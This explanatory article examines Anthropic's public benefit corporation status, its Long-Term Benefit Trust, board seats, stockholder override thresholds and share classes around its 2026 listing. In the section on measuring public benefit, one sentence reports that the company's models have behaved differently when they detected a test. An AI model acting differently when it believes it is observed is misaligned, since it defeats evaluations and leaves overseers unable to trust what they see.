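# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Corporate Structure

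## What a public benefit corporation must do, and why Anthropic became one

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses. It competes with OpenAI and Google to build the most capable AI systems. Seven people founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 19, 2026. Its legal structure differs from most listed companies' in two ways. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh other interests alongside those of stockholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, also elects most of its board. Anthropic cites both as reasons to believe it will put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict.

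### Why a safety company needs so much money

Anthropic's founders consider the technology they build dangerous. In its announcement of the Trust, the company justified building it by arguing that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, the most capable of their time, and that commercial success helps greatly to pay for them. It also hoped to draw rivals into a "race to the top" on safety, which only a viable competitor can do. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside counsel who helped design the Trust, likewise argues that Anthropic cannot lead on safety without leading in technology and sales.

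Anthropic's stock market listing and a private sale of shares to seven technology companies raised gross proceeds of about $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). But the company has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the final prospectus (Zinner, 2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion over a year at that rate (Mowshowitz, 2026). Revenue had grown 45% in three months, so Anthropic can probably pay its bills, but only if customers keep buying.

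A company in that position has reasons to cut corners on testing. Each month it spends testing a finished model delays revenue and gives rivals time to catch up. If it skips the tests and something goes badly wrong, much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from it. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and Anthropic based its argument for unusual governance on this idea. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public can't bargain over what a company does to it, and Anthropic expects AI to affect the public more than any earlier technology did. Anthropic said that profit and public benefit agree in most daily decisions, but it worried about the rare, extreme cases where they don't.

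### Stockholders, directors and the charter

Stockholders supply a company's capital in return for shares and elect its board of directors, but they do not run the company. The board appoints and oversees the chief executive, who hires the managers. The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, is the public document that sets out the company's purpose, its classes of stock and their voting rights. Like most large American companies, Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties.

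In an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect directors, remove them and sue them, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Lawyers have long argued over whether such directors may favor anyone else. In its announcement, Anthropic set that question aside and observed that each of these mechanisms pushes directors toward the stockholders' financial interests.

Delaware first allowed companies to become PBCs in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit corporation that aims to produce one or more public benefits and to operate responsibly and sustainably. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific benefit. Its directors must balance the financial interests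 of stockholders, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefits named in the charter.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opened its share sale, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." The wording has changed once. Willison (2026), a blogger, found in the company's Delaware filings that the 2021 charter referred to AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Both versions are too general to determine what a director should do about a particular model.

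### What directors risk if they get the balance wrong

The duty to balance is mandatory, but the means of enforcing it are weak. Section 365 of the Delaware statute protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed, had no conflicting personal interest, and did not decide in a way that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This standard is very easy to meet, since a decision can satisfy it even if most people think it foolish.

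Two more rules in the same section protect directors. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions, unless it would in an ordinary company. A director with a large holding of Anthropic shares can therefore count as disinterested when weighing revenue against safety. Where no conflict exists, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. The second rule matters because Delaware companies can shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

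Members of the public cannot sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model might still sue the company under other laws.

Only stockholders who own enough stock can bring that suit. Section 367 sets the threshold at 2% of the outstanding shares or, for a company listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. Several stockholders may combine their holdings to reach it. Open Casebook notes that a stockholder suing on behalf of an ordinary company faces no minimum holding.

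Anthropic's listing greatly lowered this hurdle. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, so a 2% stake would have been worth about $19 billion, which only a handful of holders could have put together. At the offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. A wealthy individual or a few hundred small holders acting together can own that many. People who care about the mission can now realistically bring a suit, but to win it they would still have to get past the protection in section 365.

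Finally, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives for promoting that benefit, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, facts about how the company did against those standards, and an assessment of its success. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but the company's charter or bylaws can require either.

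Anthropic's descriptions of the PBC form reflect this gap between the duty and its enforcement. In its registration statement, Anthropic tells investors that it is "required" to balance the three interests. When it announced the Trust, it wrote instead of "legal latitude" and conceded that PBC status does not make directors answerable to anyone other than stockholders. Both descriptions are accurate, because directors must balance the interests but decide for themselves how to do it, and almost any honest result will stand. Anthropic added the Trust because it thought the PBC form was not enough.

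### Musk's offer for Twitter

Being a public benefit corporation changes how directors can respond to a takeover offer. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report from the week of the listing, quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

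The rule behind this example comes from the *Revlon* case. As the law firm Sidley explains in *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), directors who are selling control of an ordinary company must get the best price reasonably available. Gadinis overstates the rule a little, because a board that has not decided to sell has more room to refuse. But if the board's own advisers call an offer generous, the directors have few financial grounds for refusing it, and the buyer's character is not one of them.

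If Twitter had been a PBC whose charter committed it to, say, healthy public debate, its directors could have weighed Musk's likely effect on that debate, and on Twitter's users, against the premium. No court had tested this reading of the statute in a sale of control until July 29, 2026, when Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed it in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. After MPower ran short of cash in early 2025, two of its largest lenders gained control of it through a financing deal, and some stockholders sued. According to Wachtell Lipton (2026)'s summary, the court held that PBC directors approving a change of control need not maximize stockholder value, and that they "can and must" balance the other interests as well.

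Morrison Foerster (2026) reported that the stockholders lost because they could not overcome the statutory protection for directors. The court also suggested that judges might examine such sales more closely than other decisions, under a test it called "PBC enhanced scrutiny." Reed Smith notes that the court dismissed the case without specifying what the test would involve. Little other case law exists. Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to, and the examples in Ortutay's report, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

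The PBC form protects directors who want to refuse a buyout, but it does very little to stop directors who want to accept one. If Twitter had been a PBC, its board could have turned Musk down and been fairly confident of surviving a lawsuit. It could also have accepted his offer. Twitter's users would have had no standing to sue, and its stockholders, who did have standing, would have had little reason to because they would have been paid well for their shares.

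### Delaying a model

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's most important choice, whether to release a model or delay it for safety. If a new model is ready for sale but the safety team wants three more months, the delay could cost several billion dollars. The directors would be protected from liability whether they waited or released the model, provided they informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

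A board may not need PBC status to justify delaying a product. Directors of an ordinary company can do so when they believe that a scandal would cost more than the lost sales. Anthropic has more reason than most companies to believe this. A Fortune essay by Gadinis (2026) says the company trades in "trust and predictability" and has banks, insurers and drugmakers among its main clients. The PBC form makes a difference only when waiting would be right for the public but bad for stockholders even in the long run. *Drakes Landing* suggests how much it matters then, since the court described stockholder wealth as the "sole focus" of directors of ordinary companies.

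Anthropic's rationale for existing also complicates the balance. If safety research depends on frontier models, and frontier models depend on revenue, then revenue serves the mission as well as the stockholders. A director who votes to release a model early can sincerely say that the money will pay for safety work, or that falling behind would leave the field to less careful companies. The argument may be correct, but a board could make it for every early release, and the statute does not limit how often it may do so.

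There is evidence that the company does sometimes wait. Gadinis cites the founders' letter in the registration statement, which says Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." This is the company's own account, in a document written to sell shares, though false statements in such a document carry legal liability. Mowshowitz read the same filing and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The decision to hold the model back was voluntary. The PBC form made that decision easier to defend to stockholders, but it would also have allowed Anthropic to release the model without waiting.

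### Who measures the benefit

It is hard to hold directors to the mission because, unlike profit, "the long-term benefit of humanity" has no accounting rules or auditors. The experts in Ortutay's report thought that Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, warned of a Silicon Valley "bubble" whose members sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about it. This weakness is built into the statute, because the board chooses the objectives and standards by which it is assessed.

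Anthropic's answer is Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it has put on its website for anyone to read, although the law requires a statement to stockholders only. The company arranges its public benefit work under five pillars, each of which describes a future state of the world:

- The technical problems of AI safety have solutions.
- Safe practice is universal among AI developers, with law behind it.
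- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- Everyone shares in the benefits.

This is much more specific than the charter. Journalists and investors can quote it back to the company, and Gadinis told Ortutay that the questions a listed company has to face could do as much as the formal mechanisms. But the pillars are a poor way to judge a decision like the three-month delay. Most of them depend heavily on governments and other companies, so they could be met or missed regardless of how well Anthropic behaves. They can also conflict. Under the democracy pillar, Anthropic wants democracies to "hold the lead in AI," which is a reason to move fast, and a quicker release might well spread prosperity sooner. A board could defend either choice by citing a different pillar.

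Gadinis's doubts are more about monitoring than principles. Companies that discover a failure often hide it. Anthropic has also warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover all of its deployments, so even a candid report can include only what the company has observed.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the May valuation, those shares would be worth about $48 billion. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the value rose by half and the board agreed, the fund would hold 7% of the company, and its stake would be worth slightly more than double. Possible uses include large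 donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, such as workers displaced by AI. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of the company's shares would go to public benefit, including earlier pledges. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money.

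The fund could do a great deal of good, but it cannot restrain Anthropic, because Anthropic owns it. Anthropic said it set the fund up as a wholly owned limited liability company, rather than the usual charitable form, a 501(c)(3), so that it could switch between kinds of giving. An independent charity with 5% of Anthropic would have its own board, with its own legal duties, and could criticize management or sell its shares in protest. The fund's growth also depends on the share price, so a costly delay to a model would tend to reduce the money available for good causes, which gives directors another respectable reason not to delay.

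## How the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which does not belong to Anthropic, elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021 and spent the next two years improving the design. It announced the Trust in 2023, calling it an experiment that the company was not yet ready to recommend to others.

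### A trust without beneficiaries

Most trusts exist for the benefit of particular people, who can sue if the trustee squanders the assets. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form recognized by Delaware law in which the trustees pursue an aim and there are no beneficiaries who could sue. Its aim is the same as the public benefit purpose in Anthropic's charter.

The trustees' main legal duty is to use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the same three interests that its directors must weigh. A trustee who pursued safety but ignored stockholders would be doing the job wrong.

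Because the trust has no beneficiaries, someone else has to be able to enforce that duty. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They mention no one who could sue on the public's behalf. This makes strictness riskier for trustees than leniency. Investors might sue them for pushing the company to give up revenue for safety, but would have less reason to sue if trustees let too much through, since the investors would probably have made money from it.

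### Class T stock and the board seats

The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which Anthropic created by amending its charter after a funding round in 2023. The holder of this stock elects and removes the Class T directors. The stock carries no economic rights and, according to Anthropic's registration statement, no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally.

Anthropic gave the Trust this power in stages. The board had five seats in 2023, and the Trust could elect one director at first, then two, and eventually three. Each step depended on time or on how much money the company had raised. In its announcement, Anthropic did not give the individual milestones but promised the Trust a majority within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few parties to satisfy, and that outside checks matter more as its products affect more of society. A gradual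 start also left time to correct mistakes in the design.

The board now has seven seats, and the Trust elects four of them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong dated October 7, gives the best description of the seats just before the listing. Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of preferred stock, which investors receive in private funding rounds, had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The other four seats belonged to the Trust.

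It is less clear whether the Trust can fill its seats with anyone it likes. The charter that loops read refers to a voting agreement that the Trust is apparently a party to. Anthropic had not published this agreement. It could conceivably restrict the Trust's choices, though there is no evidence that it does.

### Choosing directors and making policy

Suppose again that Anthropic's safety team wants three more months to test a model that is ready for sale. The trustees cannot order the delay. Anthropic expects its board to make the important decisions and does not expect the Trust to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. If the trustees thought the release was dangerous, they could tell the directors, who could disagree. The trustees could then remove some or all of the Class T directors and elect people more likely to wait.

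The trustees' power to replace directors probably has most of its effect before any dispute arises, by giving directors a reason to take safety seriously. It is poorly suited to emergencies, because finding qualified directors who are willing to serve takes time, and a company can release a finished model in a day.

The charter also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change Anthropic or its business. As examples, loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. With enough warning, the trustees could either persuade the directors to stop such a deal or replace them.

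Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions. When Anthropic and its lawyers presented the Trust in 2023, they wrote only that it would receive notice of such decisions. Both accounts could be right, because the trustees elect a majority of the directors, and that majority can block most things. The trust agreement might also contain a veto, but Anthropic had not disclosed its terms as of late October, according to Bilanz.

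According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees also have the right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse a request if, for example, it would expose confidential customer information or require effort that clearly outweighs the benefit. Neither exception seems likely to cover the safety tests of an unreleased model. But the trustees have to know that a test exists before they can ask for the results, and they do this work part-time.

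Finally, Anthropic consults the Trust on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. When the company introduced the policy in 2023, it said the board would have to approve any changes after consulting the Trust, though the board does not need the trustees' agreement.

### Independence from the company

Anthropic describes the Trust as independent. This could mean that the trustees have no financial stake in the company's success, that the company does not choose them, or that they have no prospect of working for it later. The rules strictly limit trustees' financial interests, place looser limits on the company's role in choosing them, and apparently do not address later jobs.

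When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic said that trustees own none of its equity, take no share of its profits and receive pay only for their time and service. They would therefore gain nothing if the share price doubled after a hasty release, whereas directors can own large amounts of Anthropic stock.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, as the boards of many nonprofit hospitals do. Trustees serve one-year terms, so each regularly needs the others' support to stay on. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, but the company cannot veto a choice.

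Anthropic's executives seem to talk with candidates during the consultation. When he joined the Trust, Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, told Anthropic that his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the Trust had convinced him that the company was serious about the risks. Meeting beforehand is sensible because trustees and executives have to work together, but it also gives the executives a say in who supervises them. A candidate whom both Amodeis distrusted would probably struggle to join the Trust.

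Anthropic's announcements about the Trust mention no waiting period before a trustee can take a job at the company. This became a practical issue in August 2026.

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee on January 21, 2026. Less than seven months later he stepped down to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported that he would answer to Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the company's board.

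Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar did Anthropic any favors as a trustee. He left the Trust before starting the job, and he does not seem to have become a trustee to get hired, since Anthropic (2026) said in January that he planned to lead two programs at Stanford University after July. The company quite possibly came to know him through the Trust, thought well of him and made an offer.

Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can become an executive almost at once. He was on the Trust when it elected one of the directors who now oversee him and his new colleagues. The larger problem is that the remaining trustees now know they could realistically get a senior job at Anthropic, that Anthropic's leaders decide who gets one, and that the job might well come with the shares they currently cannot own. A trustee who wants such a job might hesitate to remove a director whom management likes. A waiting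 period of a year or two would weaken the temptation, though it might also deter some good candidates.

### Who the trustees have been

The Trust had five initial trustees. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a policy research institute. Zach Robinson was interim head of a charity in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, led organizations working on global poverty and health.

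Shah is the only one of the original trustees who remains. Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Fontaine joined in 2025. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Cuéllar joined, and Bernanke joined that July.

The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported on October 21 that his arrival brought the membership to four, one short of the full five. The Trust had not been full since Matheny left almost three years earlier.

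None of the four has made a career in AI safety, but the registration statement Anthropic filed five days after Stubbs's appointment still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust continued to look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

The lack of a safety specialist among the trustees may not be a mistake, because their main job is to judge people. Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, has seen how institutions behave under pressure. Stubbs advises the US government as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists, and has written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI. But to tell whether directors are handling a safety problem well, someone has to understand the evidence. Without a specialist, the trustees depend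 on Anthropic's staff, or on outsiders they know to ask, to explain why a test result is alarming or harmless.

Stubbs also knew Anthropic as a customer. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he helped secure access to leading models, including Claude, while advising Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI. His departure from that role became public on October 1. A customer relationship is a much weaker tie than a job or shares, and he would have had trouble advising a university on AI without dealing with one of the main suppliers.

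### How the Trust has used its seats

The Trust has elected four directors, although in Liddell's case this is an inference.

| Director | Background | Time on the board | Evidence that the Trust elected the director |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data software company Confluent | May 2024 to May 2026 | Shah credited the Trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Since 2025 | Shah credited the Trust |
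| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official under President Trump | Since early 2026 | Inferred from the other seats |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis | Since spring 2026 | Anthropic's announcement |

When Liddell joined, Anthropic did not say who had appointed him. But when Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. The board then had seven members, and the Amodeis and Razavi held the stockholders' seats, so the Trust must have chosen the other four, including Liddell. loops reached the same conclusion by elimination.

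The Trust was slow to build its majority. It could elect one director from the start, but its first, Kreps, did not join until 2024. Hastings's appointment gave it two of five directors. Under the original plan, a third director would have given it a majority, but the board grew. The Trust had three of six directors after Liddell's appointment and four of seven after Narasimhan's. It still reached a majority within the four years that Anthropic had promised.

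All four directors have run large organizations or held senior posts in them, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Narasimhan comes closest to having relevant experience, since he has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, which companies cannot sell until a regulator is satisfied with the tests. The directors' backgrounds would suit almost any large company's board, which fits Mowshowitz's view of the Trust.

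Apart from these elections, little is publicly known about what the Trust has done. The trustees contributed commentary to Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report and have a consultative role in the RSP. There is no publicly known case of the Trust removing a director or opposing a decision by the company. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees have raised objections in private and won or have rarely objected.

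### The empty seat in October 2026

Kreps resigned in May 2026, and Loops presumes he did so because of a conflict of interest. By early October the Trust had not replaced him, though in the same period it had recruited Bernanke as a trustee and was about to add Stubbs. The Trust could still elect four of the seven directors, but it had elected only three of the six then on the board.

Suppose this board had voted on the three-month delay, with Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan for waiting and the Amodeis and Razavi for releasing the model. A fourth Trust-elected director who agreed with the first three would have carried the delay four to three, but that seat was empty, so the vote would have tied three to three. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei would therefore have decided, and the model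 would have been released.

The structure exists for cases in which management and the Trust's directors disagree, and for at least four months the Trust's directors could not have won such a vote by themselves. The trustees could have changed this at any time by electing another director. Real votes might not divide this way, since Amodei could be the most cautious director and the Trust's directors are free to disagree with one another.

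It is uncertain whether they have done so since. Anthropic's *Announcements* page showed no new director up to November 10, nine days before the shares began trading. This is weak evidence that the seat was still empty, because a company can name a director in its securities filings without announcing it separately. The registration statement gives Class T directors a majority of the "authorized" board, but that count includes empty seats, so it doesn't show whether this one was filled.

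The tie-break rule may have changed too. It comes from the charter Anthropic amended in September, and loops expected the company to amend it again just before the listing, when it would issue the founders' new Class F share. If the rule survived and the seat is still empty, Dario Amodei can still decide a tied board vote. If the Trust has elected a fourth director, its directors can outvote the other three whenever they agree, with or without the rule.

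## Who can overrule the Trust

The trustees can replace most of Anthropic's directors, but their power comes from documents that other people may be able to change. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could alter the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. Outsiders spent the next three years trying to find out. The stock market listing then gave the seven co-founders a majority of the general stockholder vote.

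### The failsafe

Morley and colleagues described three ways to make an amendment that would materially alter the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders, meaning some fixed share well above half, could impose it on the trustees.

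The same rules covered the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. This presumably stopped anyone from getting around a strict rule in one document by amending another.

Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, called the supermajority route a "failsafe." Investors wanted a remedy in case the design or the trustees turned out badly, because the Trust was an experiment and stockholders could not vote the trustees out. The lawyers said the required supermajority would grow over time, because the company would learn from experience and need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

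The override changes what the trust agreement requires of the trustees. Anthropic and some stockholders have a separate right to enforce the agreement by asking a court to make the trustees follow it.

### The argument that the Trust is powerless

The best-known criticism of the override came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, reasoned roughly as follows:

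1. Anthropic cites the Trust as a reason to expect that it will put safety and the sharing of benefits ahead of profit.
2. The Trust supports that expectation only if it can do things that stockholders oppose.
3. A large enough majority of stockholders can overrule, change or abolish the Trust.
4. Anthropic has not published the size of that majority, and a few profit-seeking investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might have enough votes to reach it.
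5. Anthropic has therefore not shown that the Trust can do anything stockholders dislike.

The conclusion is about missing evidence, so Anthropic could have answered it by publishing the documents. Stein-Perlman also worried that the right to enforce the trust agreement might give stockholders another way to control the trustees.

One reply is that investors would be foolish to do without an override. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, know of only three companies that have let self-appointed guardians of a mission overrule investors whose interests sharply conflict with it: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let a self-perpetuating group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's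 Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the partner everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel indefinitely, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter think much the same happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors tried to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. Neither group of guardians faced an override like Anthropic's, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch." They acknowledge that two cases are thin evidence, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. They also concede part of Stein-Perlman's point, agreeing that a kill switch that protects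 investors makes the trustees more likely to do too little for the mission.

### The thresholds in the charter

Stein-Perlman got the charter from the State of Delaware and published the missing numbers in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Changing the charter's provisions on the Trust required 75% of stockholder votes until November 2025, and 85% after that. The count excluded the Trust's own Class T stock and any non-voting preferred stock.

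A change could also pass, whatever the total vote, if three groups each approved it: the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock, and the holders of the other voting preferred stock. At first a majority within each group was enough. From November 2025 the charter required 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The separate Series A vote may have protected the mission a little, because the investors in that $124 million round in 2021 included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the risks of AI.

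Stockholders could not change these provisions alone, because at least 75% of the board also had to agree. On a board of seven, that means six directors. The Trust elects four, so at least three of the directors it elected would have to vote to weaken it, and the trustees could remove directors who tried to do so.

This evidence resolved much of the original criticism. Holders of just over 15% of the votes could block the 85% route, and the founders could block the other one. Stein-Perlman could not work out from public records how many votes Amazon and Google had, but any nonvoting stock they held did not count. He tentatively came to see the thresholds as very reasonable. An independent source also told him that the enforcement right was normal under Delaware law and would matter only if the trustees broke the rules.

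The trust agreement was still secret, however, and it mattered as much as the charter. The charter gives the Class T share its power to elect directors, but the trust agreement determines who controls that share, so changing the agreement could take away the Trust's power without any change to the charter. In the charter as it stood shortly before the listing, loops found no way for other stockholders to override the Trust, and converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's own consent. This led loops to conclude that any override must be in the trust agreement.

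### What Anthropic has now published

Anthropic ended most of this secrecy on October 26, 2026, when it filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits. The exhibits include the trust agreement, the founders' agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and five charter and bylaw documents, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out large parts of its supplier contracts.

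After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. His summary does not give the votes each group would need or what they could change, so this remains his interpretation. Anthropic has also planned for the Trust's power to end. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that the filing covers what would happen if the Class T stock went away, with the stated aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

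### Five classes of stock

The listing rearranged the votes needed to override the Trust. Anthropic's registration statement describes five classes of common stock, and only Class A trades on the exchange.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
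| F | The Founder LLC, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

The general vote covers stockholder proposals and the three board seats the Trust does not fill. Selling more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders generally will not affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote."

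This probably means outside investors can't use the failsafe on their own. Without the founders, they can cast at most 49.9% of the general vote, which is short of any supermajority. If Anthropic kept an override based on that vote, nobody can use it unless the founders agree.

### How the founders use their share

The Founder LLC belongs to Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so four must agree when all seven are in place.

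If no majority can agree, the founders' 50.1% share splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so in effect the Class A holders decide. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favor of a proposal, the founders' share would split the same way, and the proposal would pass with 60% of the total. This should be rare, because seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority. A deadlock can happen only if someone abstains or if a departure leaves an even number of members.

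Founders can lose their place in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause," according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story about a draft of the filing. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Reuters story suggests that founders' successors count toward the three. If so, the share could outlast the founders' careers.

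Once it ends, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would normally need two annual elections to replace most of a board like that. The Class T share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### If public investors want less spending on safety

Suppose a group of investment funds thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety research. They propose a resolution to cut that spending and persuade every other outside holder of Class A stock to support it. The founders vote the Class F share against the resolution, and it fails.

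The funds could try to elect new directors instead, but the founders' votes decide the three seats open to stockholders and the Trust fills the other four. Even if the founders were deadlocked and the funds won all three seats, the funds would still hold a minority of the board. They could sue the directors for neglecting stockholders' interests, but directors of a public benefit corporation have strong legal protection. Otherwise they can complain or sell their shares. A falling share price might worry management but would not give the funds more votes.

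### If the founders and the Trust's directors disagree about a release

Suppose the safety team again wants three more months to test a finished model. The four Trust-elected directors want to wait, and the Amodeis and the third stockholder-elected director want to release it.

The Class F share does not help the founders here, because the board can settle the matter without a stockholder vote and only the Trust can remove the directors it elected. If all seven seats are filled and no director changes sides, the model's release is delayed. The majority could also replace Dario Amodei as chief executive if he refused to comply. The same rules would let those four directors insist on a release that the founders thought reckless.

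The directors have to learn of the problem in time. Anthropic has set up a board committee on safety and risk. KSL reports that its members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the Trust. They seem well placed to raise the alarm, but they would still depend on what the staff told them.

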